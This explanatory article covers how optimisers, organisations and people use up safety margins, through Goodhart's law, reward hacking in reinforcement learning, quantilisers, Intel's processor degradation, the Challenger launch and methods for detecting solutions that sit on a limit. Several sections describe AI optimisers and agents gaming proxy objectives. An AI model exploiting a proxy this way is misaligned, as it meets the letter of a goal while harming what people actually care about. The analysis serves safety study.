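The designer needs to know how wrong the model is at the chosen setting, because a search tends to pick settings where the model underestimates the temperature. A model with an average error of 0.1 °C across all settings could be wrong by 3 °C at the one the optimiser picked. Measuring the real chip at that setting, with a sensor that wasn't used in the search, would show the error. If the measurement agrees with the prediction, and temperature is the right thing to limit, running at 95 °C uses almost none of the safety margin.

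## When the limit is only a stand-in for safety

A limit can fail even when the limited quantity is predicted and measured accurately, because that quantity may be only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what matters. A voltage cap, for example, is meant to limit wear over years, which is much harder to measure than voltage.

Suppose an engineer caps a processor at 1.30 V because earlier chips with that cap lasted ten years. Those chips spent 5 per cent of their time at 1.30 V, and lower voltages caused almost no wear. An optimiser that kept the new chip at 1.30 V all day would cause ten years' wear in six months without exceeding the cap.

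### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. This is *Goodhart's law*, now better known in the wording "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. In its basic model, a regulator can't observe the real goal, so it permits every state in which some measure passes a threshold. A safety limit works the same way. For example, a 95 °C limit on a chip permits every setting with a sensor reading of at most 95 °C, however hot the rest of the chip is, and an optimiser then picks the fastest of those settings. The table applies the four variants to this limit, with invented examples.

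| Variant | Why the measure stops tracking the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors | The fastest permitted layouts tend to be those with the hottest point far from the sensor |
| Extremal | The search reaches conditions where the usual relationship fails | The hottest point is 3 °C above the reading when all cores share the work, but 15 °C above it when one core does everything |
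| Causal | An intervention changes how the measure relates to the goal | A fan aimed at the sensor lowers the reading but not the hottest point |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | A supplier who is paid for each chip that passes puts the sensor in a cool corner |

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the extremal variant with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design range. If a crane must stop when the gauge reads 100 km/h, but the gauge never shows more than 90, the limit never stops the crane.

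They consider the regressional variant unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, using Bayesian statistics. Both can be right, because the Bayesian correction described earlier can remove the average error but can't identify which chip has the misleading sensor. *Embedded Agency* calls the extremal variant harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

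*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and doubts that Goodhart had the regressional variant in mind. The categories still help a designer choose a remedy. A larger safety margin can cover ordinary sensor error, but the one-core problem shows up only in tests run under the conditions the optimiser will choose. The remedy for the fan is to keep the sensor out of the optimiser's reach.

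The safety margin needed depends on how large the gap between the measure and the goal can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Pushing the measure further is useless for the goal in the weak form of the law and harmful in the strong form, and long tails make harm more likely. If a chip's hottest point is never more than 10 °C above the reading, a margin of 10 °C is always enough, but if gaps of 40 °C can occur, even rarely, a thorough search may find one.

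### Variables left out of the objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a related problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). A system that optimises a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be very undesirable if people care about one of those variables.

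The hydraulic cylinder described earlier partly fits this pattern. Its objective left out both pressure and wall stress, but only pressure ended at its maximum. An omitted variable goes to an extreme when moving it there improves the objective and nothing else stops it first.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's remark is less obviously true when a system only has to keep its variables at plausible values, but it still counts keeping a quantity steady as potentially dangerous. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that a system would choose extreme values only if it knew its environment perfectly. Uncertainty can hold an optimiser back, but only from risks to its own objective. For example, an optimiser has a reason to avoid a high voltage that might crash the chip during a speed test, but the score gives it no reason to avoid a voltage that causes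 wear two years after the test.

In *Edge instantiation*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim about advanced AI, which he presents as a hypothesis. For most objectives that people might write down or teach, he expects the highest-scoring solution to be at an edge of the solution space that they would consider a "weird extreme". He also expects the problem to persist after designers patch it. For example, if a designer adds a temperature limit, the optimiser may keep the chip cool but run it at a damaging voltage.

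The basic argument about limits explains why solutions are often at an edge, but not why they would be strange. The microwave device that an AI agent designed ended at the minimum trace width and was still an ordinary copper cross. A solution at an edge is likely to be strange when the objective and limits omit something people took for granted, as with the negative thicknesses.

### When everything competes for the same resources

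Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such omissions are certain to do harm. Their model makes these assumptions:

- A person values several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- The attributes share limited resources, so more of any one leaves less for the others.
- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- A robot has an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and it eventually raises that objective as far as the resources allow.

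"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the robot in its model settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve its score.

In their example, the designers of a website value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, each measured by a number. The total value is the sum of the four numbers, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best outcome is 5 for each, a total of 20.

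Now suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The optimiser raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

The loss would be larger if diversity and well-being could become negative. The second theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must have a low enough minimum.

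In this model, a limit on a missing attribute also determines its final value, so a designer who sets the minimum at a barely tolerable level will get a barely tolerable result. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of shared resources. In reality, some improvements help several things at once. For example, a lighter aircraft can carry more and burn less fuel, so an optimiser that aims only for a larger load may save fuel too.

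Among the remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied is having the robot hold constant every attribute that its objective leaves out. If the objective values the other attributes correctly, it can then rise only when the total value rises. But this is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of the attributes.

Another remedy is to update the objective regularly. At each update, the person chooses the attributes for which extra resources would currently do the most good, then changes the objective again before the robot has gone too far. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

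### Why progress can reverse at a limit

In reinforcement learning, optimising a proxy reward can bring real progress until the search reaches a limit, and harm after that. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with geometry. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The possible frequencies form a shape with flat faces, and any reward is a linear function of them. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear programme, like the data-centre problem. The proxy and the true reward each have a direction in which they rise fastest, and the angle θ between these directions measures how much the two rewards differ.

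Suppose a program can raise a chip's benchmark score by tuning its software or by increasing its voltage. Let y be the amount of tuning, at most 1, and x the extra voltage, at most 3. The proxy score is x + 2y. Each unit of voltage adds one point of speed but causes two points of wear, so the true value, after subtracting wear, is 2y − x. The angle between the gradients of the proxy score and the true value is about 53 degrees.

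The proxy rises most steeply when tuning increases by two units for each unit of voltage. When tuning reaches its limit, x is 0.5 and the true value has risen from 0 to 1.5. From then on, only more voltage can raise the score. When x reaches 3, the proxy score has doubled from 2.5 to 5, but the true value has fallen to −1.

This matches Karwowski and colleagues' general explanation. If the search starts inside the shape and θ is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises at first. When the search reaches a face, it has to turn, and the true reward may fall in the new direction. This is less likely when θ is small and more likely as the search continues.

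The researchers tested this on simulated grids, trees and randomly generated problems. For each one, they generated a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts, then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. Because the problems were artificial and the rewards randomly chosen, this rate does not estimate how often real systems fail. It also includes small falls.

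They also derived a rule that stops the search when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the chip example, the first stage has the steepest possible gain, about 2.24 per unit, and the threshold is 1.79. The second stage gains only 1 per unit, so the search stops at the turn, where the true value is highest.

This rule prevented a fall in the true reward in every experiment, but it lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. It protects against the worst true reward within the angle θ, so it can stop too early when the proxy is better than the designer feared. If extra voltage caused no wear in the example, stopping at the turn would give a value of 2.5 when 5 was available. If the designer sets θ too small, the protection can fail completely.

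Two AI projects from 2026 described earlier met a stated requirement without achieving its purpose. In the farming study by Charan and colleagues, the optimiser chose impractical fertiliser doses that were within the loose, fixed bounds. Those bounds were a poor stand-in for how much fertiliser a crop can use, because that amount changes as the crop grows. In the study by Reed and colleagues, the AI agent's highest-scoring pulse sequence beat the published one, as required, but did worse under a condition that the test left out. An ordinary search for a higher score is enough to explain both results, without any intention to evade a rule.

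### Intel's unstable processors

Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors show that limits on power and temperature can fail to prevent wear. Some Intel processors have features such as Thermal Velocity Boost, which Intel says raises the clock speed when thermal headroom and power budget are available.

In February 2024, Intel began publicly investigating reports of crashes. Two months later, it told makers of motherboards, the main circuit boards that supply processors with power, that many boards disabled safeguards by default. These safeguards limit how long a processor runs at high voltage and clock speed. *In Light of Stability Concerns, Intel Issues Request to Motherboards Vendors* (Bonshor and Smith, 2024) includes Intel's message and measurements of an i9-14900K processor under heavy load. With default settings, the processor drew up to 415 W on one board and 375 W on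 another, well above Intel's limit of 253 W.

Intel announced in September 2024 that it had traced the problem to a circuit that distributes the processor's clock signal (Thomas Hannaford, *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*). High voltage and temperature age this circuit, which shifts the timing of the signal and makes the system unstable. Intel adds that the effects of high voltage can accumulate, raising the minimum voltage the processor needs.

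Hannaford lists four causes of this ageing. Most of the fixes are updates to *microcode*, the low-level software that helps a processor's circuits carry out instructions.

| Cause | Fix | Optimisation or fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Motherboard settings exceeded Intel's power guidance | Intel's default settings, May 2024 | Optimisation: board makers wanted more speed |
| Enhanced Thermal Velocity Boost let i9 chips stay in faster states when hot | Microcode 0x125, June 2024 | Both: the feature exists to use headroom, but it had a bug |
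| Microcode requested high voltages too often and for too long | Microcode 0x129, August 2024 | Mainly a fault |
| Microcode and start-up software requested high voltages, especially when the chip was idle or lightly loaded | Microcode 0x12B, September 2024 | Mainly a fault |

The motherboard settings are the clearest case of optimisation pressure. Bonshor and Smith explain that manufacturers raise power limits to make their boards outperform competitors'. Some makers added a profile with Intel's recommended settings, which improved stability but reduced performance. The optimisers here were people and companies, and they exceeded the recommended limits openly.

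The voltage requests look more like a programming error. In a July 2024 update, Hannaford said a microcode algorithm was making incorrect requests. When Intel compared microcode versions 0x12B and 0x125 on an i9-14900K, any difference in performance was within the normal variation between runs. Since the extra voltage produced no measurable gain in speed in those tests, an optimiser that scored only speed would have been unlikely to choose it.

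TechPowerUp reported on a leaked Intel document that identified an incorrect value in the boost feature's algorithm as the root cause. Intel then said in June 2024 that the bug might contribute but was not the root cause, according to The FPS Review's *Intel Provides an Update on 13th and 14th Gen Core CPU Instability*. The final list of four causes fits Intel's June statement better than the leaked document.

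The fourth cause shows most clearly why power and temperature are poor proxies for wear. An idle processor uses little power and usually stays cool, so both readings can be far below their limits while the voltage is high enough to age the circuit. The 0x129 update added a more direct limit by restricting voltage requests above 1.55 V. But a voltage cap is still a proxy, because ageing also depends on temperature and on how long the voltage stays high.

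Intel released another update, 0x12F, in 2025 after a limited number of reports about systems that had run light workloads for several days. These systems had shown an unwanted rise in voltage, according to heise online's *Intel Raptor Lake*. Intel again measured no loss of performance and said the root cause had not changed. These updates reduce further ageing but don't reverse it, so Intel directed owners of processors that kept crashing to customer support and extended the warranty.

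The product's design may also have left less room for mistakes. Intel's *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors* explains that the 12th generation is not at risk because its voltages and boost speeds are lower. The newer chips' higher speeds probably made such software errors more damaging, though they did not cause them. Intel attributes only a small number of the crash reports to oxidation inside the chip, a separate manufacturing fault unrelated to optimisation.

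### Quantilisers

If the highest-scoring option is the one most likely to exploit a bad proxy, a designer can build the system so that it doesn't always choose that option. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces one such method, the *quantiliser*, developed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. Its example of the problem is an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores the risk of causing a crash.

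A quantiliser starts with a *base distribution*, such as the actions people normally take. It ranks these actions by their proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Suppose an engineer has records of 1,000 processor settings, one of which damages the chip. With q = 0.05, the quantiliser picks one of the fastest 50 at random. Even if the damaging setting is among them, the chance of picking it is 2 per cent. A program that always picked the fastest setting would certainly choose the damaging one if it ranked first.

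More generally, a quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So if costs are never negative and a random action from that distribution has an expected cost of C, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most C/q. In the example, C is a 0.1 per cent chance of damage and q is 0.05, so the limit is 2 per cent. A smaller q allows a higher average score but weakens the guarantee.

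A quantiliser may still choose settings close to a limit. Suppose the recorded temperatures are spread evenly between 75 and 95 °C, and hotter chips are always faster. The fastest 5 per cent of settings then all produce temperatures between 94 and 95 °C, so a designer who wants more headroom has to lower the limit.

The guarantee also covers only a single choice. If a program makes 100 independent choices, each with a 2 per cent chance of damage, the chance that at least one causes damage is about 87 per cent. Treating a whole sequence of actions as one choice avoids this, but the engineer then needs a base distribution of complete sequences.

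The hardest part may be finding a suitable base distribution. If the usual actions carry a small risk of an enormous loss, C can already be too high, and dividing it by q makes the bound even higher. A new type of chip has no record of normal use, and settings that were safe on an older model may damage it.

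## How people and organisations use up safety margins

Motherboard makers raised the power limits on Intel's processors without needing a search program. An organisation can also use up a safety margin without anyone deciding to, when many people each make their own work a little cheaper or easier and the small changes add up.

### Rasmussen's model

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as a space with three boundaries. Past the first, the company fails financially. Past the second, the staff have more work than they will accept. Past the third, the work is no longer safe. His model works as follows:

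1. Rules leave people some freedom in how they do a job, and conditions change from day to day, so people keep trying slightly different methods.
2. Managers press for lower costs, which moves the work away from financial failure.
3. Staff look for ways to save effort, which moves the work away from an unacceptable workload.
4. Both pressures push the work towards the boundary of safe performance.
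5. If the work crosses that boundary and nobody can reverse the step, an accident may follow.

A numerical solver's limits are written down, but in an organisation nobody may know where the third boundary is. Hazardous plants usually have several layers of protection, so when one fails, another still prevents an accident. This also hides the failure, because someone who skips a check sees nothing go wrong. How much danger that person is in depends on which other checks people elsewhere have skipped.

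Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes too many passengers, overloaded lorries, extra equipment that made the ship less stable, and pressure to save time. Different departments and companies made the decisions behind these problems, and none could see the combined effect.

The model implies that a larger margin may not last, because people will probably adapt to it. A safety campaign can counter this, but only while it continues. Rasmussen prefers showing people where the boundary is and letting them practise working near it. He argues that this may be safer than demanding a very large margin, which people under pressure will erode in unpredictable ways.

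His evidence comes largely from accidents, including those at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. Inquiries can show that an organisation drifted towards danger before an accident, but not how many others drifted just as far and then stopped, because nobody investigated those.

### The law of stretched systems

Rasmussen's model explains how an existing margin shrinks, while the *law of stretched systems* describes what happens to a new one. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) states that every system operates at its capacity and that people use any improvement to work harder or faster. With the better cooler, the invented processor likewise ran faster and, once the voltage limit was higher, just as hot as before.

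Woods quotes a review of military equipment from the 1991 Gulf War. Designers meant much of it to reduce operators' fatigue and simplify their tasks, but commanders used it to demand more from the operators. The law summarises many such observations in workplaces. It is more a rule of thumb than a law of physics, because it doesn't predict how much of an improvement people will use up.

### The Challenger launch

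The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart just over a minute after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. When the rocket ignited, the pressure inside opened a small gap in the joint within about 0.6 seconds, and the rings had to expand fast enough to fill it. A compressed ring at 75 °F (24 °C) recovers its shape five times as fast as one at 30 °F (−1 °C).

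The day before the launch, the forecast for launch time was about 26 °F (−3 °C). On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at about 53 °F (12 °C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended that NASA not launch if the rings were colder than that.

Their experience went no lower than 53 °F, and nobody knew at what temperature the seal would fail. NASA had no launch limit for the temperature of the joints, but the booster's specification gave a range of 40 to 90 °F, which Thiokol's Allan McDonald took to cover every part. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, said it applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55 °F. McDonald replied that so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after several hours at −100 °F. On Mulloy's reading, the range was a poor proxy for the safety of the O-rings,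 because they could be far colder than the propellant.

In a conference call that evening, a NASA engineering director, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that the company was proposing a new limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers and engineers left the call to confer. According to the Commission, a senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The company then recommended launching.

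Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly. That night its staff instead found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. There was too little evidence about cold joints for either side to prove its case, so the decision depended on which side had the burden of proof.

The air temperature at launch was 36 °F (2 °C), 15 °F colder than at any earlier launch. The coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28 °F (−2 °C).

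The flight records contained a stronger warning than the managers saw, because they had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights ranged from 53 to 75 °F and showed no clear pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66 °F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63 °F or colder. If damage were unrelated to temperature, there would be a less than 1 per cent chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest.

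These counts cover the joints between the booster's main segments, the kind that failed. Joints at the nozzle often had damage on warm flights too. Higher pressure in a leak test could also have caused damage by blowing holes in the putty that protected the rings, and all four cold flights came after NASA had raised that pressure. But only two of the 11 warmer flights with the higher test pressure had damage in the main joints, so the test does not explain the whole pattern.

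### How damage became acceptable

The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings at all. The table shows how NASA and Thiokol responded when it did.

| Flight | What engineers found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | The first erosion of a ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | The top-level review for the next flight did not mention it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | NASA accepted further erosion, because the calculated maximum was 0.090 inches and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
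| January 1985 | Hot gas had passed the first ring in a main joint | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the second was also eroded | Mulloy imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 decision left a margin of 0.005 inches between the worst expected erosion and the worst that a test ring had survived. In 1985, a ring lost almost twice the calculated maximum. Mulloy explained that the calculation had assumed the first ring would seal. Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing, and he compared this with the 0.053 inches found in 1981 to argue that the main joints had a wide margin. Both margins measured how far the damage was from causing failure, although the original design allowed no damage.

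The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted increasing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette. A run of successes is weak evidence of safety. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still be about a 38 per cent chance of 24 successful flights in a row.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance* in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. People depart slightly from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard for judging the next one. Vaughan argued that the managers followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly break the rules to keep to a schedule. Each decision seemed reasonable in the light of the one before.

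The Commission put more blame on the managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the Commission's view was that the managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's explanation gives too little weight to the power managers used over engineers.

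The records support part of each account. NASA did review the damage and formally accept it, as Vaughan says, but not everyone came to see it as normal. A NASA engineer, Leon Ray, called the unchanged design "unacceptable" in 1977. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that without immediate action the company risked losing a flight. Normalisation can explain why the managers felt safe, but not why these warnings failed to change their minds.

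### Do safer cars lead to riskier driving?

Individuals may also use up a margin. *Risk compensation* is the claim that people who have more protection take more risks.

The best-known evidence concerns cars. In the 1960s, the US government required them to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without such devices.

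In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman used trends in road deaths, together with economic and other data, to estimate what the death rate would have been without car safety rules, and compared this with the actual rate. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his conclusion that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". His figures suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died and more non-fatal accidents had happened.

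Suppose a region would have 120 road deaths a year without the safety devices, and 100 with them if nobody drove differently. Peltzman's result corresponds to 120 deaths with the devices, meaning riskier driving cancelled the whole benefit. If there were 110 deaths, it would have cancelled half.

Other researchers soon challenged Peltzman's method. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) objected to how Peltzman had combined different kinds of deaths and to his proxies for some causes. When Robertson accounted for motorcycles in the model and removed the misleading proxies, the results suggested that the rules had reduced deaths. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that Peltzman's equations were unstable, which makes their estimate of deaths without the rules unreliable.

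*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) used later data and found some riskier driving, but the safety devices' protective effect appeared to be much larger. In an interview with Chris Strong, Peltzman called his 1975 study "primitive" and said he had never advised anyone not to wear a seat belt (*Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*). He added that his critics accept that people respond to regulation this way but disagree about how much.

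Drivers may adapt more to anti-lock brakes, which help them steer while braking hard, than to a padded instrument panel, because they can feel better brakes every time they stop hard but benefit from the padding only in a crash. The German researchers Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared otherwise similar taxis in Munich and found that those with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without. Part of the reason may be that taxi drivers gain more than most people from driving faster.

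We can't tell from theory alone how large the response will be. The processor whose designer subtracted 25 MHz from its score for each degree ran at about 82 °C. With the better cooler and the voltage limit of 1.40 V, the same optimiser would choose about 89 °C, because each extra unit of speed now adds less heat. It would use more than the whole improvement, even though its objective penalises heat. If the penalty rose more steeply at high temperatures, the optimiser could use only part of the improvement. We would need measurements to know which case applies to drivers.

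Measured responses also vary with the change in safety. A review published by Science Serving Society rejects the term "risk compensation" because it implies a narrower range of responses than researchers have found and assumes an explanation for them. The review prefers "human behavior feedback".

### How people differ from automated optimisers

People and programs can both use up a margin, but programs can usually try far more options. The space shuttle flew 24 times in less than five years before the Challenger accident, while the AI agent's campaign in Reed and colleagues' pulse-sequence project scored roughly 170 sequences a second. These figures are for different tasks. Much of the difference comes from the simulator, because a program that had to launch a rocket for every trial would also be slow.

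People may also know unwritten reasons for a margin. Woods argues that machines are literal-minded and cut off from the world, while people understand the context and have a stake in the outcome. He calls this *Norbert's Contrast*, after the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He bases this argument on studies of people at work, but does not measure how often people and machines respect the same unstated limit.

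He was also writing in 2002, long before AI agents built on language models. The language model in Charan and colleagues' farming study, for example, did take the crop's growth stage into account. People can also lack this knowledge. The senior NASA officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it.

Fear of the consequences of failure gives people another reason to keep a margin. McDonald told NASA that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the tested range. This reason doesn't apply to a solver unless its objective includes a penalty for failure. But people also fear delays and lost contracts, and Boisjoly believed that Thiokol's managers were under a lot of pressure to launch. None of this evidence measures whether fear makes people safer than programs overall.

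The slower pace of human decisions does give people time to object. Boisjoly wrote his warning six months before the accident, and his managers could have acted on it at any time before then.

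## How designers detect solutions that sit on a limit

People can object to a shrinking margin only if they notice it, and an optimiser's score doesn't show how much headroom is left. Designers can check the headroom with a series of tests, the easiest of which use only the solver's output. Others need new calculations, measurements from a running system or a second model.

### List the active limits

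Many numerical solvers report a multiplier for each limit along with the solution. This multiplier, also called the shadow price, is the gain from relaxing the limit by one unit. The designer lists each limit with its headroom and its multiplier. For the invented processor with its original cooler, the temperature limit has no headroom and a multiplier of 22 MHz per degree. The voltage limit has 14 mV of headroom and a multiplier of zero.

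The limits with the largest Lagrange multipliers deserve the most careful checking, because performance depends heavily on where they are set. The list also needs the headroom, because a design can be close to a limit whose multiplier is zero. Here, the voltage is only about 1 per cent below its limit.

A list of the limits a solution sits on can't include a limit that nobody wrote down. Methods that only compare scores, such as most evolutionary algorithms, don't produce Lagrange multipliers, so their users have to move the limits and rerun the optimiser to estimate how much each one affects the best score.

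### Move each limit and solve again

In a *limit-relaxation test*, the designer changes one limit slightly, runs the optimiser again and compares the two solutions. If the solution moves with the limit, that limit determines the design; otherwise, the objective or some other limit does. For example, when the processor's designer minimised energy per calculation, the best voltage was 0.84 V, and a small change to either limit would not alter it.

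Moving each limit in both directions helps designers detect whether it constrains the solution. Raising the processor's voltage limit from 1.30 to 1.32 V changes nothing, but lowering it to 1.28 V makes it active and reduces the clock speed by about 24 MHz. Re-solving also shows how the design changes. In the data centre, for example, an extra kilowatt shifted power from group A to group B.

The test needs two extra runs for each limit, and more if the search involves chance. Janković, Taherpour and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Weak-Driving Quantum Speed Limit via Drift-Aware Shooting Methods*, ran it while designing control pulses that carry out an operation, called a gate, on two coupled electron spins. Their program, MAGICARP, generates a whole pulse from a small set of parameters, and a bound limits the size of each parameter. They tried four bounds, 100 gate durations from 5 to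 25 nanoseconds, and 24 starting points for each combination, a total of 9,600 runs.

| Bound on each parameter | Runs that succeeded | Median energy of successful pulses | Highest energy of any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17.8% | 0.86 | 9.5 |
| 0.15 | 27.5% | 0.99 | 13.3 |
| 0.22 | 25.2% | 1.06 | 26.2 |
| 1.00 | 24.6% | 1.02 | 8,200 |

The success rates look low because they include gates too short for any run to succeed. For gates of 14 nanoseconds or longer, 54 per cent of runs succeeded.

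Loosening the bound from 0.15 to 1.00 produced no more successes, and the successful pulses used about the same energy. GRAPE, a different method with no such bound, found pulses with nearly the same energy. The bound therefore did not determine the successful solutions, but it strongly affected the failures. The worst failed run with the loosest bound used more than 800 times as much energy as the worst with the tightest.

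A limit can therefore be inactive at the best solution and still contain the damage from a search that goes wrong. These failures were simulated, but such a pulse could be harmful on real equipment. Janković and colleagues recommend a tight bound of about 0.1 to 0.2, and say that it neither reduces accuracy nor increases energy use. Their results suggest an exception for short gates. With a bound of 0.10, the first success came at 16.8 nanoseconds, compared with about 14 for the looser bounds, so the tightest bound did affect gates between those durations.

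### Check the ends of the search ranges

If a parameter ends up at the edge of its tested range, it may be there only because the search could go no further. To check, the designer widens the range and runs the search again. An audit found this problem in the spectrometer project described earlier.

Designers can check whether any variable in the result is near the end of its allowed range. This requires only the result and the ranges, but it gives false alarms when there are many variables, because even a random setting usually has some variables near the ends of their ranges. A value exactly at the end is stronger evidence that the optimiser was pushing against the limit.

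The check can also miss an active limit that involves several variables. In the data centre's best split, both groups of machines are in the middle of their ranges, even though the power supply and the cooling system are at their limits.

### Record headroom while the system runs

The previous checks examine a design before it is used. Once the system is running, a log can record the smallest headroom, the time spent near each limit, and how often a protective system activated. Comparing logs from before and after an optimisation shows how much headroom it used. For example, if a chip's peak temperature rises from 80 to 92 °C, the optimisation has used 12 of the 15 degrees of headroom below the chip's 95 °C limit.

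Designers can miss a solution that sits on a limit if they look only at averages. For example, a chip with a 95 °C limit that spends half its time at 66 °C and half at 94 °C has an average temperature of 80 °C. That average is 15 degrees below the limit, but the chip spends half its time only 1 degree below it.

Scrbak and Manne (2025), in *Power-Aware Performance*, show the same effect in one of AMD's processors for AI and scientific computing. They set its clock to 1,700 MHz and measured its power every millisecond. These measurements showed brief power surges that made the clock speed fluctuate, but the average power did not. AMD's logging tool, Omnistat, records power, temperature, clock speed, power caps, errors and automatic slowdowns, and is designed to use no more than 1 per cent of the system's capacity. Even millisecond measurements are too slow to detect voltage droops, which Scrbak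 and Manne say occur over nanoseconds to microseconds.

Designers can also detect lost headroom from changes in performance. Scrbak and Manne cite the training of Meta's Llama 3 language model, where throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day because of higher midday temperatures. Machines with plenty of thermal headroom would not need to slow down at midday.

Logs should include quantities with no set limit, since an optimiser may use more of them to meet its target. In the quantum-control study, only Krotov's method reached the required accuracy for a 12.5-nanosecond gate, but it used 19.6 units of energy, while MAGICARP's closest attempt used 2.2. Someone who compared only accuracy would have judged Krotov's method the best without seeing how much more energy it used.

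A log's usefulness depends on its sensors and on which quantities it records. The hypothetical chip that ran at 1.30 V all day never exceeded its voltage cap, so a count of violations would have stayed at zero. A record of time spent at the cap would have exposed the problem within a day.

### Retest the winner

A design can have a margin on every listed limit and still depend on conditions that the search never varied. Designers can detect this by changing those conditions and retesting the same design. This kind of test exposed the weakness of W_rev, the highest-scoring pulse sequence described earlier.

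Janković and colleagues compared 50-nanosecond pulses from three methods, all with an error of at most 1 in 100,000. They then changed the strength of the coupling between the spins by up to 10 per cent without adjusting the pulses. With a coupling error of −5 per cent, fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect gate, fell to 0.881 for MAGICARP, 0.854 for GRAPE and 0.794 for Krotov's method. The Krotov pulse used 14 times as much energy as the MAGICARP pulse but was less robust to this error. When the spins were more strongly coupled, a coupling error of a few per cent ruined the pulses from all three methods.

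The designer should also test the winning solution on a model that the search never used. The researchers did part of this by running each stored pulse through a separate calculation instead of relying on the optimiser's own score. A separate calculation can catch mistakes in the optimiser's approximations, but this one used the same description of the spins and left out noise. An error in that description would affect both scores. A model built on different assumptions, or a measurement on the real device, would be a more independent test.

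A retest is also no longer independent if designers use it to choose a solution. If they test 20 candidates on the second model and keep the best, they favour candidates that benefit from that model's errors, as in the optimiser's curse. The final check needs a model or measurement that was not used to make the choice.

### Test for clusters at a threshold

A single design may be close to a limit by chance. With hundreds of designs, designers can check whether more of them lie just inside the limit than chance would explain. Economists call such an excess *bunching*.

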